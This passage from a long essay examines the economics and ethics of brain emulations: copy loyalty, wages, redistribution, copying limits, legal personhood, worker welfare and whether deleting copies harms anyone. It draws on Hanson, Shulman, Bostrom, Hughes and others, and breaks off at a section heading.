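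Salamon's talk suggests a better test, in which researchers repeatedly start a person from the same saved state and vary the situation. Someone who behaves well only when she knows she is being watched would find this hard to prepare for, because she wouldn't remember the earlier trials. The test is only possible after scanning, so it would make sense to scan a fairly large group and test their emulations before deciding whose copies to run in large numbers. Salamon concedes that moral objections might prevent such testing.

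Careful selection also requires someone who can decide who is scanned. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) tentatively favour open research and open-source software, which they think would make emulation safer if operators can keep their computers secure. Under that policy, one project could choose its volunteers well while another scanned whoever it expected to be most profitable. The benevolent lineage would then have to survive in the market that Shulman describes. If scruples made its copies 5% less productive, they would lose their hardware to competitors unless they had already gained enough power to change the rules.

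### Hanson's reply

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson (2011) thinks Shulman has shown at most that organisations of emulations might be somewhat larger than human ones. Evolution and human institutions have both produced plenty of loyalty on small scales and much less on large ones. The parts of one brain share aims more closely than the members of a species do, and members of a team share them more closely than citizens of a nation. Hanson infers that shared values are hard to maintain. But this history is weaker evidence about copies than about ordinary people, because no nation has ever consisted of copies made from one saved state of a mind.

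Shared values also do not ensure coordination. Two copies of a general may want the same victory and still send their reserves to the same bridge, because neither knows what the other has done. A commenter on *Shulman On Superorgs* added that a group can coordinate without sharing most of its values. For example, members who put the orders of a particular hierarchy above their own lives can disagree about everything else and still act together.

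Hanson also objects that uniform copies would be bad at specialising and inventing. If every worker is a brief copy of one central emulation, whatever a copy learns on the job may be lost when that copy ends. Copies that run for longer can adapt to their tasks, but there may be no easy way to merge a thousand adapted minds back into one. The emulation that is best on average may be much worse at each job than the best specialist. If specialists did 30% more work, a group that used only one template would lose far more than the 5% advantage that won it the market in the earlier example.

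A superorganism could avoid part of this loss by keeping a separate saved state for each trade. But those states would differ in training and experience, so the operators would have to check the loyalty of each one. Hanson suspects that Shulman thinks of values as a small file that designers can copy unchanged into every part of a large system. If values are mixed up with the rest of the mind, they may change as the mind adapts, and finding the differences may take a lot of work.

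*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which Shulman co-wrote, later accepted that much of this is true of humans. It describes human values as a combination of rules of thumb, intuitions and habits of thought, and allows that new experiences might shift similar values in artificial minds. It still concludes that an institution could probably prevent such drift. For an important decision, the institution could start several freshly reset minds (possibly emulations), brief them differently and let them debate. For decisions by minds that had kept running, it could take a majority vote, which would cancel out random changes but would not help if the same experience had pushed every voter in the same direction.

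Stronger loyalty might have drawbacks. Genetic and cultural evolution have long adapted people to work in loyal teams, so Hanson expects that making them even more loyal would sacrifice something else, such as mental agility.

Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade would secure most of the productivity gains without any special loyalty. Before a copy was made, an emulation could agree to the terms of the copy's life, including its starting resources and that it would end when it could no longer cover its expenses. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land didn't yield enough, and they didn't need to share values with their competitors. Hanson grants that selection would favour people who accept such terms peacefully, but much less strongly than it would favour devotion to a group in Shulman's scenario. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to stop other people's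 copies from robbing or enslaving them, and he thinks applying the same rules within a copy family would cost little more.

This is a good answer for ordinary work. An employer could use contracts to start workers fresh or to test a thousand versions of a course. But the copy might change its mind after an hour, and then somebody would have to end it by force, whereas a loyal member would go willingly. How much that difference matters depends on how many emulations would try to escape, which nobody can learn by asking people who have never been copied.

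Contracts are less useful in war and politics, where there may be no court to enforce them, so Hanson's case there depends on his doubts about large-scale loyalty. He accepts in a postscript that copies of one intensely trained emulation might fill all the jobs in a certain range, and that these workers would coordinate a little more easily. But he sees no particular reason for this to produce much more coordination among larger groups.

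How far copies could be kept loyal depends partly on how long a copy needs to learn a job and how long it can run before its values change too much to trust. Nobody can measure either yet. If a copy is trustworthy for a month and needs a day to prepare, replacing it every month wastes about 3% of its time. If it needs three weeks, replacement wastes about 70%. Guards and clerks might need only a day. A minister or a diplomat might need years to get to know particular people, and by then her values could have changed. A superorganism's soldiers might therefore stay exactly as loyal as they were when it was founded, while its leaders came to have different aims.

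## The case for rights, redistribution and limits on copying

Hanson deliberately leaves most regulation out of his forecast, and Shulman expects countries that restrict useful practices to lose out to competitors. The bioethicist James Hughes has more faith in democratic politics. His 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg* attacked Hanson's 1994 paper as a "dismal, elitist utopia", and in 2006 the two argued about it by email. They published the exchange, with closing remarks, as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007).

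### Hughes against Hanson

Hughes imagined a few successful emulations ruling over masses of copies who earned just enough for electricity and disk space, while most biological humans had no work. Selection would remove any emulations who might have wanted a union or a minimum wage. Owning shares didn't reassure him, because he had money in mutual funds and still felt that elites he couldn't hold to account were deciding his future. He also expected most people who believed Hanson's forecast to demand a ban on emulation.

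Hanson replied that Hughes had misread him. He had said that emulations would be cheaper than human workers, not more capable. He had not predicted a ruling elite or a few very rich emulations, and he had suggested taxing copies to compensate people who lost out. Above all, he had written a forecast, and he had left out regulation of emulations because he had thought about it only a little and felt unsure.

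Hughes apologised for his tone but conceded little of his argument. He pointed out that the paper's abstract mentions taxing emulations only as something to do "at worse". In his closing remarks he accepted that Hanson had meant to forecast rather than recommend, but he still doubted that the paper had kept the two apart.

Hughes and Hanson never agreed on whom redistribution should help. Hughes wanted money to go from rich to poor, and Hanson asked who the poor would be. A copy on $10,000 a year looks poor beside a biological human on $50,000, but if the copy belongs to a family of a million copies, the family earns $10 billion. The human may also be closer to starvation, because food and rent cost more than hardware. Hanson counted at least five ways of identifying the poor, one of which includes the copies that a law would prevent from existing. Hughes answered that only existing people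 have rights. Their disagreement on this point is moral, so no discovery about emulations would settle it. Hanson thinks creating lives worth living is good, so he counts the prevented lives against any policy that raises wages by limiting the number of copies, though he doesn't always consider them decisive.

The sociologist Steve Fuller returned to the debate in a review of *The Age of Em* that Hanson quotes on his blog. Fuller thinks Hughes treated the scenario as an exaggerated version of present-day capitalism, whereas Hanson used it to rethink capitalism from the ground up, since a copied worker is both labour and technology. Fuller sees the central problem as how humans and emulations, who need different surroundings, could live together peacefully and fairly. He fears that emulations might come to neglect humans much as humans neglect other primates. Hanson answers with his comparison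 of humans to retired people, who live peacefully alongside workers. But he also expects capital to keep taking a large share of income and its ownership to stay very unequal. In the debate he had made no prediction about ownership, so this brings him closer to what Hughes feared.

### Minimum wages and limits on hours

A minimum wage would raise the pay of emulations in legal jobs and reduce the number of those jobs. Hughes accepted this, and compared it to the laws that sent children to school, which gave parents less economic reason to have children.

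Hanson objects that employers could hide copies. Suppose it costs $1 a year to run an emulation and the legal wage is $100. John Smith, himself an emulation, wants to start a business that needs 10,000 workers. Obeying the law would cost him $1 million a year, while secretly running 10,000 copies of himself would cost $10,000 plus the expense of concealing the computers. His copies are unlikely to report him.

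The temptation grows with the gap between the legal wage and the running cost. If inspectors caught one offender in ten each year, the fine would have to be $9.9 million to make Smith's scheme unprofitable. With a legal wage of $10, he would save only $90,000, and a fine of $900,000 would be enough. Hanson doubts that regulation could raise wages above about ten times their unregulated level. He told io9 that places with a high minimum wage would become less competitive.

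Hughes replied that people evade labour laws today and nobody concludes that we should abolish them. He admitted that he sped to work every day and had got only two tickets in ten years, because posting enough police along the road would cost too much. Trackers in cars could catch nearly everyone. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, similarly suggest that a digital inspector could search a private computer, report only whether it had found a crime, and discard its memory of everything else. That would remove much of the objection to searches, but it would work only on machines the authorities could find. Bostrom and Shulman add that cryptography might make some things easier to hide.

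Hughes also proposed a 50-hour week and a rule that emulations must spend at least 30% of their processing time on themselves. Under the second rule, an employer would pay for ten hours of hardware to get seven hours of work, so the hardware cost of each working hour would rise by 43%. The rule would give employers far less reason to cheat than a hundredfold wage would, and it would give workers leisure directly. A copy made for eight hours of work would run for nearly eleven and a half hours. But employers would still prefer workers who spend their free time practising for the job.

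### A guaranteed income

Hughes supported a basic income, which would let emulations refuse bad jobs and support biological humans who owned no shares. Bostrom had already explained why a state can't promise a basic income to every emulation while letting them copy themselves freely. The number of claimants could double within days, so even extraordinary economic growth would not keep the scheme solvent.

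The number of emulations can grow faster than the supply of hardware, because halving an emulation's speed roughly halves its cost. Hardware that runs one emulation at human speed can instead run a thousand at a thousandth of that speed. If the state paid every emulation $20,000 a year, someone could fill that hardware with slow copies and collect $20 million a year.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020) explain in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that changing the size of the payments wouldn't make the scheme work for biological humans. If everyone received the same amount, it would fall towards the running cost of a digital mind, which is too little to keep a human alive. If the money went where it did the most good, it would go to digital minds, because the money needed to keep a human alive for one more day might run a digital mind for another year. For the scheme to support humans, the state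 would have to restrict copying or favour humans over digital minds with an equal claim and greater need.

A state could instead pay one income per scanned person, shared among all their copies. This would limit the total cost, but each member of a family of a million would get 2 cents a year. Paying according to each copy's income would instead favor large families. In *Em Redistribution*, Hanson argues that it would take money from the descendants of less successful people and give it to the descendants of the most successful, who have the largest copy families and the lowest incomes per copy. He adds that a state might require biological humans to become emulations before receiving aid, because emulations are cheaper to support. People who believe that their emulation would be someone else would think that accepting this condition meant dying so that a stranger could receive the aid.

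### Making people pay for their copies

Shulman and Bostrom ask what would happen if people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. They argue that societies would surely limit this, perhaps by issuing permits or requiring parents to post a bond that covered each child's needs. If such limits would be fair to humans who could reproduce that quickly, similar limits may be fair to emulations.

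An endowment rule of this kind would alter Hanson's contract lawyer example. Suppose a lawyer's hardware costs $10,000 a year, she works 5,000 hours a year, and investments earn 5%. Under the rule, whoever makes a copy must give it $200,000, enough to pay for its hardware indefinitely. At first, 10,000 lawyers earn $100 an hour, and their fee halves each time their number doubles. Without the rule, lenders would finance copies until 500,000 lawyers were earning $2 an hour, which just covers their hardware.

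The rule's effect depends on whether the maker can claim the copy's wages. If so, an investor needs $10,000 a year for a 5% return on the $200,000, which they can get by taking $2 for each hour worked. Copying would continue until the fee was $2, as before. The copy would benefit from being able to survive losing her job, but while she worked she would be no richer than a copy made with a loan.

If the law forbade investors from claiming a share of copies' wages, they would stop funding copies, and only people who wanted copies for their own sake would pay for them. A biological human with $1 million in shares could endow five copies. An emulation who earned 10 cents an hour more than her hardware cost would need about 62 years to save enough for one, even if she reinvested everything. A lawyer earning $100 an hour could afford two a year.

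So the lawyers could still drive down their own pay. Together they earn $1 million an hour, or $5 billion a year, however many of them there are. If they spent it all on endowments for new copies, they would add 25,000 lawyers a year, and the fee would fall to $2 after about 20 years. It could then fall further, because endowed lawyers don't need wages to survive. If only a few lawyers did this, the fall would take longer, but their copies would gradually become the majority.

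The rule would therefore give each copy some capital and delay the fall in wages, but not prevent it. The delay would be much shorter if the economy doubled every month, because returns would be so high that $1,200, about six weeks' running costs, would support a copy indefinitely. The lawyers could then endow more than 4 million copies a year.

Legislators would also have to decide how large an endowment to require for a copy made for an hour's work. If they required enough for a lifetime, hardly anyone could afford short-lived copies, which do most of the work in Hanson's forecast. If they required only an hour's running costs, the rule would change nothing for those copies.

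### Copying quotas

A quota limits numbers directly, so it doesn't depend on interest rates. If the state allowed only 20,000 contract lawyers in the same example, the fee would stay at $50 an hour. Each permit would be worth $48 an hour, or $240,000 a year, to its holder. Employers who held the permits could choose among many willing emulations and pay them about $2 an hour. If the state auctioned the permits, it would collect most of the $48 and could spend it on anybody. The lawyers would gain only if they owned the permits.

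A limit on the total would not stop selection, because all 20,000 lawyers could be copies of one person. Hanson told Hughes that preventing selection would also require strictly limiting how many copies could be made of each individual. He called the necessary controls far more draconian than China's limits on births. Hughes was willing to accept limits on reproduction because he thought the right to reproduce has to be balanced against other rights. The novelist David Brin, who commented on the debate, expected emulations to think it moral to copy themselves and immoral for humans to stop them.

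A quota on how many emulations could run at once might also endanger existing workers, because an employer could free a permit for a better-trained worker by deleting an older one. Shulman and Bostrom already expect economic pressure to erase obsolete minds, and such a quota would add to that pressure. A limit on the number of copies made would avoid this incentive, because deleting a worker would not allow the employer to make another copy.

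### Bostrom's tax and subsidy

Bostrom wants to change which kinds of mind prosper by taxing the outsourcing of mental faculties and subsidising eudaemonic minds. He prefers a tax to a ban because a ban would waste a lot of productive capacity.

Suppose an emulation can do her accounts or translate a letter herself for $1.50 each, or pay a module $1 for the accounts and 20 cents for the translation. With a tax of 60 cents on each purchase, she would do her own accounts but still buy the translation. The tax would discourage outsourcing only where it saves little. Bostrom would consider a ban only for the most dangerous types of non-eudaemonic mind.

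The tax on outsourcing looks easier to administer than the subsidy, because a purchase leaves a record. To pay the subsidy, officials would have to determine which minds are conscious, for which there is no agreed test, and which activities those minds value for their own sake. If the state paid emulations to play music, some would play only for the money, and the most competitive would play no more than the rules required. The subsidy would then favour minds that were good at qualifying for it. Both measures would also lower output, putting any state that adopted them alone at a disadvantage, which is why Bostrom appeals to a singleton.

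### A capital stake for every biological human

During the debate, Hughes asked whether Hanson would give mutual fund shares to everyone in rich and poor countries, and said he would welcome it. When wages fall, the shares would help people who own nothing else. If only biological humans received them, copying emulations would not increase the cost, but emulations would not benefit.

People might sell their shares before the boom or spend the money too quickly. A government could prevent this by holding the shares in trust and paying out part of the return, but then everyone would depend on that government. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars, revolutions and confiscations kept happening at their historical intervals, but measured in digital rather than biological time, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them to live out a normal lifespan.

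They suggest that everyone should have a fantastically good life and at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, and that humanity as a whole might control at least a tenth. For 8 billion people, the individual shares add up to only 0.0008% of the total.

Shulman and Bostrom defend leaving humans a small share by comparing three policies. The first gives everything to humans, the second gives everything to digital minds that gain much more welfare from the same resources, and the third gives those minds 99.99% and humans 0.01%. A utilitarian who wanted to maximise total welfare would find the third policy about 99.99% as good as the second. Humans might find it at least 90% as good as keeping everything, because 0.01% of an enormous economy could still make them very rich. But the economy must grow 10,000-fold before 0.01% of it equals everything produced today,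 and during the transition that share would leave people destitute.

Getting the digital majority to respect the arrangement permanently is harder. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of contented minds who want to uphold it. They ask whether designing minds to consent would be wrong, as many people think engineering a child's preferences would be, and give two reasons it might be more acceptable. Programmers have to give a new mind some preferences, since there is no obvious default, and they might be able to avoid leaving it with suppressed desires that conflict with the chosen ones.

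Neither reason applies well to emulations. The scanned person's own preferences are an obvious default, and an editor who added loyalty to biological humans might not remove that person's old resentments. Developers could still choose to scan people who already supported the arrangement, though the copies might change their minds because of their own experiences.

### Protection from torture, theft and deletion

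An article at Econlib (2016) argues that without moral or legal barriers, the makers of emulations could treat them as slaves. At first, humans would control which brains they copied and where the copies woke up. According to the article, the only selfish reason not to enslave workers is that employers don't know what each one can do. With emulations, an employer could start a few dozen copies, threaten them with death, and use the results to decide how much to demand from all the other copies.

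Hanson told io9 that slavery is hardly profitable when wages are near subsistence, because a free worker then costs little more than a slave. This is some reassurance about an unregulated market, though it doesn't protect against cruelty for its own sake. By the same reasoning, a successful minimum wage would make slavery more tempting, so a government that raised wages would need stronger protection against forced labour.

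Thieves could torture a stolen copy of an emulation for secrets or make it compete with the original. Hanson warned in 1994 that torture would leave no physical evidence and that one theft could lead to millions of enslaved copies. Bostrom and Shulman say that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking, and they want something like child protection services for minds inside private computers. Giulio Prisco hoped that developers could adapt the technology that restricts copying of films and music, though he expected hackers to get around it.

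Bostrom and Shulman argue that asking emulations for their consent would not be enough, because one unusually compliant person could copy herself into an enormous exploited underclass. They want regulators to prevent the creation of minds whose lives would not be good enough, whether because of how they are treated or because of their own nature. Hanson's lawyer may make any copy she thinks would find its life worth living, but under Bostrom and Shulman's rule a regulator would also have to agree, and would need a way to judge whether the copy's life would be good enough.

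A right against forced deletion could be expensive. Suppose a machine costs $10,000 a year and runs three copies a day for eight hours each, or about 1,100 copies a year. A copy retired at a thousandth of its working speed would cost $10 a year to run. After one year, the retirees would cost more than the workers, and the bill would keep growing unless hardware became cheaper. Employers could store the copies as saved states for much less, but a copy that nobody restarts is hardly better off than a deleted one. The cost would be manageable if most short-lived copies were content to end, as Hanson expects, and only a few claimed the right.

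### When one voter becomes a million

Copying would also undermine the rule of one person, one vote. In an electorate of 10 million, a candidate who could afford 10 million copies of herself would win. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once anybody can mass-produce supporters for a cause, democracies will have to change the voting rule or regulate copying. They would also consider limiting the political power of illegally made copies, so that nobody could benefit from breaking the law.

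Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their vote with their copies. Nobody could then gain votes by copying themselves. But a million copies who had lived apart for decades, with different jobs and friends, would still have one vote among them. They could pay most of a country's taxes and have almost no say in how it spent the money.

Hughes suggested a parliament with two chambers, one based on personalities and the other on bodies. Suppose a country has 10 million biological humans and a billion emulations descended from 1,000 scanned people. If each personality has one vote in the first chamber, humans have 99.99% of the votes. If every human and every running emulation has one vote in the second, emulations have 99%. If both chambers had to approve every law, neither group could confiscate the other's property. But the chambers might agree on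 very little, which would leave existing laws in force and favour whoever already owned the most.

Hanson thought in 1994 that large copy families could easily choose representatives, since any member might speak for the rest. Elections would be harder to schedule because a fast emulation would experience a four-year term as millennia.

### What existing law would cover

All these proposals assume that an emulation can hold rights, which existing law does little to support. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require special protection for brain activity and the information drawn from it. This would probably cover recordings from a living volunteer, but might not cover a scan of preserved tissue, which records the brain's structure after death. UNESCO's non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, adopted in November 2025, recommends that governments protect mental privacy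 and neural data. Both texts protect people from the misuse of data about their brains, and a mind built from that data would need a separate basis for any rights of its own.

Some American states, however, have laws that could deny emulations legal personhood. Idaho's 2022 statute denies personhood to artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects, and a Utah law of 2024 stops government bodies from recognising a similar list of entities as legal persons. An emulation's lawyer could argue that its intelligence is not artificial, because it is human and nobody designed it. A court might reject that argument, or accept it but classify the computer running the emulation as an inanimate object. Either ruling would conflict with Shulman and Bostrom's principle of "substrate non-discrimination", under which two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have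 the same moral status, whatever they are made of.

Marinotti and Lubin (2021) use the television series *Upload* to show what life without legal personhood could be like. In it, a company called Horizen scans dying people and charges a monthly fee to keep them in a virtual afterlife. One man, Nathan, has to accept its terms of service on a hospital gurney, and loses the ability to own property, make contracts or go to court. The terms bind him forever, but he has no remedy if Horizen breaks them.

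An emulation in Nathan's position could not own the endowment or the permit that these proposals would give her. A legislature might let a trustee hold the money for her, much as American states let people leave money in trust for a pet. She would still need someone else to go to court if the trustee stole it.

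## Whether working emulations would have good lives

Bostrom and Shulman want regulators to stop anyone from creating emulations whose lives would not be good enough. Regulators would then have to judge how life on a subsistence wage feels, and whether ending a copy after an hour harms anyone. If they also set the number of copies, they would have to weigh many modest lives against fewer rich ones. These three questions need separate answers, because someone could think the work pleasant and the endings harmless and still object to the number of copies. All three assume that emulations would be conscious.

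### Poverty without hunger

An emulation who earns too little runs slowly or stops, rather than going hungry as a biological human would, and feels nothing while stopped. In a passage quoted in Caplan's *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Hanson writes that poor emulations need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, pain, sickness or dirt, and could enjoy excellent entertainment in their time off. He adds that they would feel little shame about being poor, because most people around them would be poor too.

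Hanson made a similar point in the discussion on *Superintelligence 18*, arguing that low pay does not make a worker anything like a slave. He said that most people in history were poor, and that the typical poor person did not live like a slave. When another participant objected that competition would weed out emulations who cared about comfort, Hanson replied that surroundings can be luxurious without being distracting.

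A faithful emulation need not feel hunger or pain, but it would still have the brain circuits for both. What it felt would depend on the signals its virtual body sent to those circuits. An operator could send the signals of a healthy, well-fed body at almost no cost, but sending those of a starving body would cost just as little. An emulation's comfort would therefore depend more on who controlled its virtual body than on its wage.

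*High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence on whether people can be satisfied with very little money. It reports 2,966 interviews at 19 sites on five continents, mostly with people who live by farming, fishing, herding or foraging. Only 64% of the households received any cash during the study, and at most sites the estimated income was below $1,000 per person a year. People rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, and the average was 6.8. Four sites averaged above 8, and the lowest averaged 5.1.

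These scores are much higher than one would expect from national polls. In the Gallup World Poll, no country with output per person below $4,500 averaged more than 5.5. But Gallup asks people to place their lives on an imaginary ladder, and that question produces lower scores, by about one point in the latest comparison. Subtracting a point from 6.8 leaves 5.8, which is still above the averages for Gallup's poor countries, though the gap between the two questions tends to be wider at low incomes.

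Richer respondents were somewhat more satisfied, but wealth explained only about 5% of the variation between individuals. Also accounting for each person's village raised this to 35%. Galbraith and colleagues think social support and trust may matter more than money.

Other research is less encouraging. *Happy just because* reports that 474 adults in three Indigenous societies, in Bolivia, Cameroon and Indonesian Borneo, rated their satisfaction only slightly above neutral. Respondents mostly gave reasons when they were dissatisfied, most prominently health, followed by social life. This supports Hanson in one respect, since emulations could avoid illness altogether. But they might lack a social life, because a copy that works alone for an hour has none.

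The comparison with emulations has a more basic weakness, which is that the surveys show people don't need much money to be satisfied with their lives, but provide little evidence about people who must sell most of their waking hours. A family that grows its own food may have almost no cash and still have land, neighbours and control over its working day. An emulation on a subsistence wage would rent everything she needed to exist, and on Hanson's guess she would work 12 hours a day to pay for it.

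### Whether employers would want happy workers

Bostrom thought competition would push employers towards whichever mood produced the most work. In the experiments reported in *Happiness and Productivity*, Oswald, Proto and Sgroi (2015) made randomly chosen people happier and found that their output rose by about 12%.

Sgroi describes the design in a briefing also called *Happiness and Productivity* (2015). More than 700 people took part. In the first experiment, some students at Warwick University watched ten minutes of comedy and others watched a neutral clip or nothing. They then had ten minutes to add up sets of five two-digit numbers, and their pay depended on how many they got right. The comedy raised reported happiness by about one point on a seven-point scale. Students who had watched it attempted more sums but were no more accurate. In another version, the researchers gave people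 chocolate, fruit and drinks costing about $2 per person, and output rose by almost 20% for a short time.

Employers could produce this kind of happiness in emulations very cheaply. They could show one emulation the comedy, save her state while she was still laughing, and start a million copies from it. With hardware at $2 an hour, a 12% gain is worth 24 cents an hour. In a market where a 5% advantage is enough to drive out rivals, employers who ignored this gain would probably be driven out by those who used it.

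But Oswald and colleagues compared cheerful students only with students in an ordinary mood, not with frightened ones. The cheerful students produced more because they tried harder, and an employer might get the same effort through fear or by editing a worker's motivation directly. The experiments give some reason to expect contented workers, but they don't show that frightened ones would produce less.

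Evidence from a real workplace agrees with the experiments. Bellet, De Neve and Ward, in *Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?* (2024), followed sales staff at the British telecoms company BT for six months. They used changes in the local weather to separate the effect of mood on sales from other influences, and found that staff sold more when they were happier. This seems most relevant to emulations who deal with customers, because customers may notice a worker's mood.

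Emulations differ most from human workers in how employers could respond to their grief. In a fourth experiment, Sgroi and his co-authors found that people who had recently experienced a bereavement or serious illness in the family were less happy and less productive, and that the effect lasted about two years. To restore that productivity, a human employer has to help the worker recover. An employer of emulations could instead restart the worker from a copy saved before the death. The market would then penalise unhappy workers without giving anyone a reason to prevent what made them unhappy.

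Resetting would also change the economics of long hours. Pencavel (2014), in *The Productivity of Working Hours*, studied records of British munitions workers in the First World War, most of them women. Their output rose in proportion to their hours up to about 49 hours a week and more slowly after that. A 70-hour week produced little more than a 56-hour week. If an emulation worked 12 hours a day, or 84 hours a week, and tired as these women did, her employer would be paying to run her for many hours that produced almost nothing. Employers seeking efficiency might therefore allow some leisure to emulations who keep running.

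An employer who wanted 70 hours of fresh work could get it without exhausting anyone by starting ten short-lived copies from one rested state and running each for seven hours. None of them would get a day off, but each would experience only seven hours of work after what felt like a good night's sleep, which doesn't sound terrible. Whether this is acceptable depends largely on what one thinks about ending each copy after the seventh hour.

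### Docile workers and frightened ones

In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan asks why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. Hanson predicts how emulations will behave from how people behave in general, and Caplan thinks selecting such people would make much of Hanson's detail wrong.

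Whether docile workers would have good lives depends on what makes a life good. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter, would ask how the work felt. Someone who thinks a good life consists in getting what one wants would say the workers had good lives if they wanted nothing but work. Others believe certain things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them, and would think a contented worker with no friends was missing something.

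Bourget and Chalmers (2023) surveyed 1,785 philosophers in 2020 for *Philosophers on Philosophy* and asked many of them what well-being consists in. About 53% accepted or leaned towards an objective list of goods, 19% towards the satisfaction of desires and 13% towards hedonism. Philosophers may be wrong, but most of them apparently think a worker's well-being depends on more than whether she is content.

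The survey also covered the "experience machine", an imaginary device that would give its user any experiences she liked while cutting her off from the real world. Only 13% of the philosophers would enter it, and 77% would not. This matters for emulations because their employers could control what they believed. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine an emulation called Emma who does office work best when she believes that she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice vacation. Her memory of the vacation could be accurate apart from the date, if an earlier Emma took one before the company saved her state, or the company could have invented it. She would feel the same in both cases, but in the second her good mood would depend on a lie.

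Hanson says emulations could avoid hunger and pain, but Caplan also asks why their makers wouldn't threaten them with both. In his book, Hanson answers that employers today very rarely use pain, which suggests that it doesn't motivate people well in modern jobs. Caplan replies that employers avoid it because free workers would quit. Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union used pain freely on workers who couldn't leave. Even Stalin's nuclear scientists, who did very demanding work, feared execution if they failed to build a bomb.

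I think Caplan is right about the inference, though one of his two objections weakens the other, since an employer who had copied the most docile people would have less need to threaten them. Threats would be a greater danger to emulations not chosen for docility, such as stolen copies. A thief would have no reputation to protect, and the copy would have nowhere to go. Rights would help the copy only if somebody found the machine. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the fear of having your mind run by someone hostile is worse if you believe that your emulation would be you.

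### Wanting to live and having a good life

Hanson usually judges a life worth living if the person living it wants to go on. Selection makes this test less reliable. Suppose 1,000 emulations work for subsistence pay. Half are happy and want to continue. Of the unhappy half, 400 end their lives, and the other 100 carry on because they are afraid of dying. All 600 who remain want to live, but one in six is unhappy. If fear also makes those 100 willing to be copied at a wage the others would refuse, their copies could fill the whole market.

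People also want to stay alive for reasons that have little to do with enjoying life, such as having children or spouses who need them, hoping to do some good, or expecting dying to be unpleasant. A woman might have no wish to die and still see no point in creating another person to live the same life. Wanting to continue a life is different from thinking it was worth starting, and an employer who copies an emulation is starting a new life.

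Hanson has answered critics by asking what they think of the past, when most people also led poor lives full of work and death. If such lives aren't worth living, most humans who ever lived would have been better off not existing, and the critics must wonder whether their own existence justifies what their ancestors went through. Critics can reply that nobody has to choose whether the past should have happened. A person can be glad that her ancestors lived, wish they had lived better, and prefer a future with better lives to one with more lives.

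An emulation's wish to live is still some evidence that its life is good, and an outsider who overrules that wish needs a good reason. The evidence would be stronger if unhappy emulations could end their lives painlessly, if they had no dependants, and if employers had not chosen them for their fear of death. A regulator could also ask emulations whether they would want someone else to have a life like theirs.

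### Whether ending a copy harms anyone

Suppose an emulation with 40 years of memories saves her state at nine o'clock. A copy started from that state works until ten and then ends, while the original carries on. The copy's end could be a death, or it could be one person losing an hour of memories.

Bourget and Chalmers found no consensus on what makes someone the same person over time. About 44% of the philosophers they surveyed favoured a psychological view, on which a person continues as long as her memories, character and intentions do. Another 19% favoured a biological view, on which she continues as long as her body stays alive, and 15% thought identity is a further fact beyond body and psychology.

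They also asked about two imaginary procedures:

| Procedure | Survival | Death | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| A teletransporter rebuilds the person from new matter | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
| A digital emulation replaces the person's brain | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |

The people McKenzie and colleagues surveyed, who work on preserving humans for revival, are much more optimistic about emulation. Of the 22, 16 at least leaned towards thinking it would be genuine revival.

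These answers about whether the scanned person survives don't settle whether ending a copy is a death. Someone who holds the biological view may deny that the emulation is the original person but still think that it is a person and that ending it is a death. Even supporters of emulation disagree, according to McKenzie and colleagues. Some believe that each branch becomes a distinct person at once, so ending it is a death. Others think that identity consists mainly of memories, and that deleting a branch may be permissible as long as the memories survive elsewhere.

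If memories are what matter, the harm of deleting a copy should grow with the time since it split off. In the example, the copy loses one hour out of roughly 350,000. After ten years of separate life, a fifth of her memories would exist nowhere else, and deletion would also end any friendships she had formed. Hanson's comparison with forgetting a party therefore fits only copies that end soon. It does not support deleting an experienced worker because a better one has become available.

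Death may also be bad because of what it takes away. Bradley and Saad note that on this account death could be much worse for an emulation than for a human, since she might otherwise have lived indefinitely. How much she loses depends on the life she would otherwise have had. She would lose more if a law guaranteed her a slow retirement than if her only alternative was more work at subsistence pay. It would be odd, though, for an employer to justify deleting her by citing the poor terms he had offered.

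### Whether another copy adds anything

In *Replication Ethics* (2019), the physicist Adrian Kent asks whether repeating a good life does any good. He imagines several terminally ill 21-year-olds, all equally admirable. Researchers can scan their brains and let them live out their lives on an isolated computer. They can either run N different people once each or run one of them, Alice, N times. Every run of Alice is identical, and no run affects the others or the outside world. Running Alice repeatedly is cheaper because it needs only one scan, so if each life adds the same value, the researchers should choose N Alices.

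Kent finds it hard to believe that a billion Alices would be as good as a billion different people. The milder form of this intuition, which he calls "replication inferiority", is that repeated lives are worth less than different ones. The stronger form, "replication futility", is that repeating Alice's life adds nothing. One argument for futility is that identical runs might amount to a single experience. If someone split every wire in a computer lengthways, it would be hard to say whether the computer was running one mind or two.

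Kent extends both ideas to lives that are nearly identical. If a second Alice adds nothing, a second Alice who briefly sees a slightly different shade of red can't add much. Near-identical lives are more relevant to an emulation economy, where copies would share a past but do different jobs. Applying the ideas to them would require a measure of how different two lives are, and nobody has one. Kent also worries that such a measure could assign less value to existing people, or to animals, because their lives were similar.

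The idea would make a large difference to the value of big copy families. Suppose each extra copy counts for 1% less than the one before. A family of n copies then counts for

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99^(n−1),

which never exceeds 100 lives, even if the family has a billion members. A thousand such families would count for at most 100,000 lives. The 1% is invented, but any fixed discount sets some ceiling.

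Suffering is a problem for this approach. If repeating a good life adds nothing, torturing a second identical copy should add nothing to the harm of torturing the first, and few people would accept that. Discounting repeated happiness but not repeated suffering would avoid this conclusion, but it would need a further argument. It is also much easier to believe that a second Alice adds little to the universe than that her life is worth less to her.

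### Many modest lives or fewer rich ones

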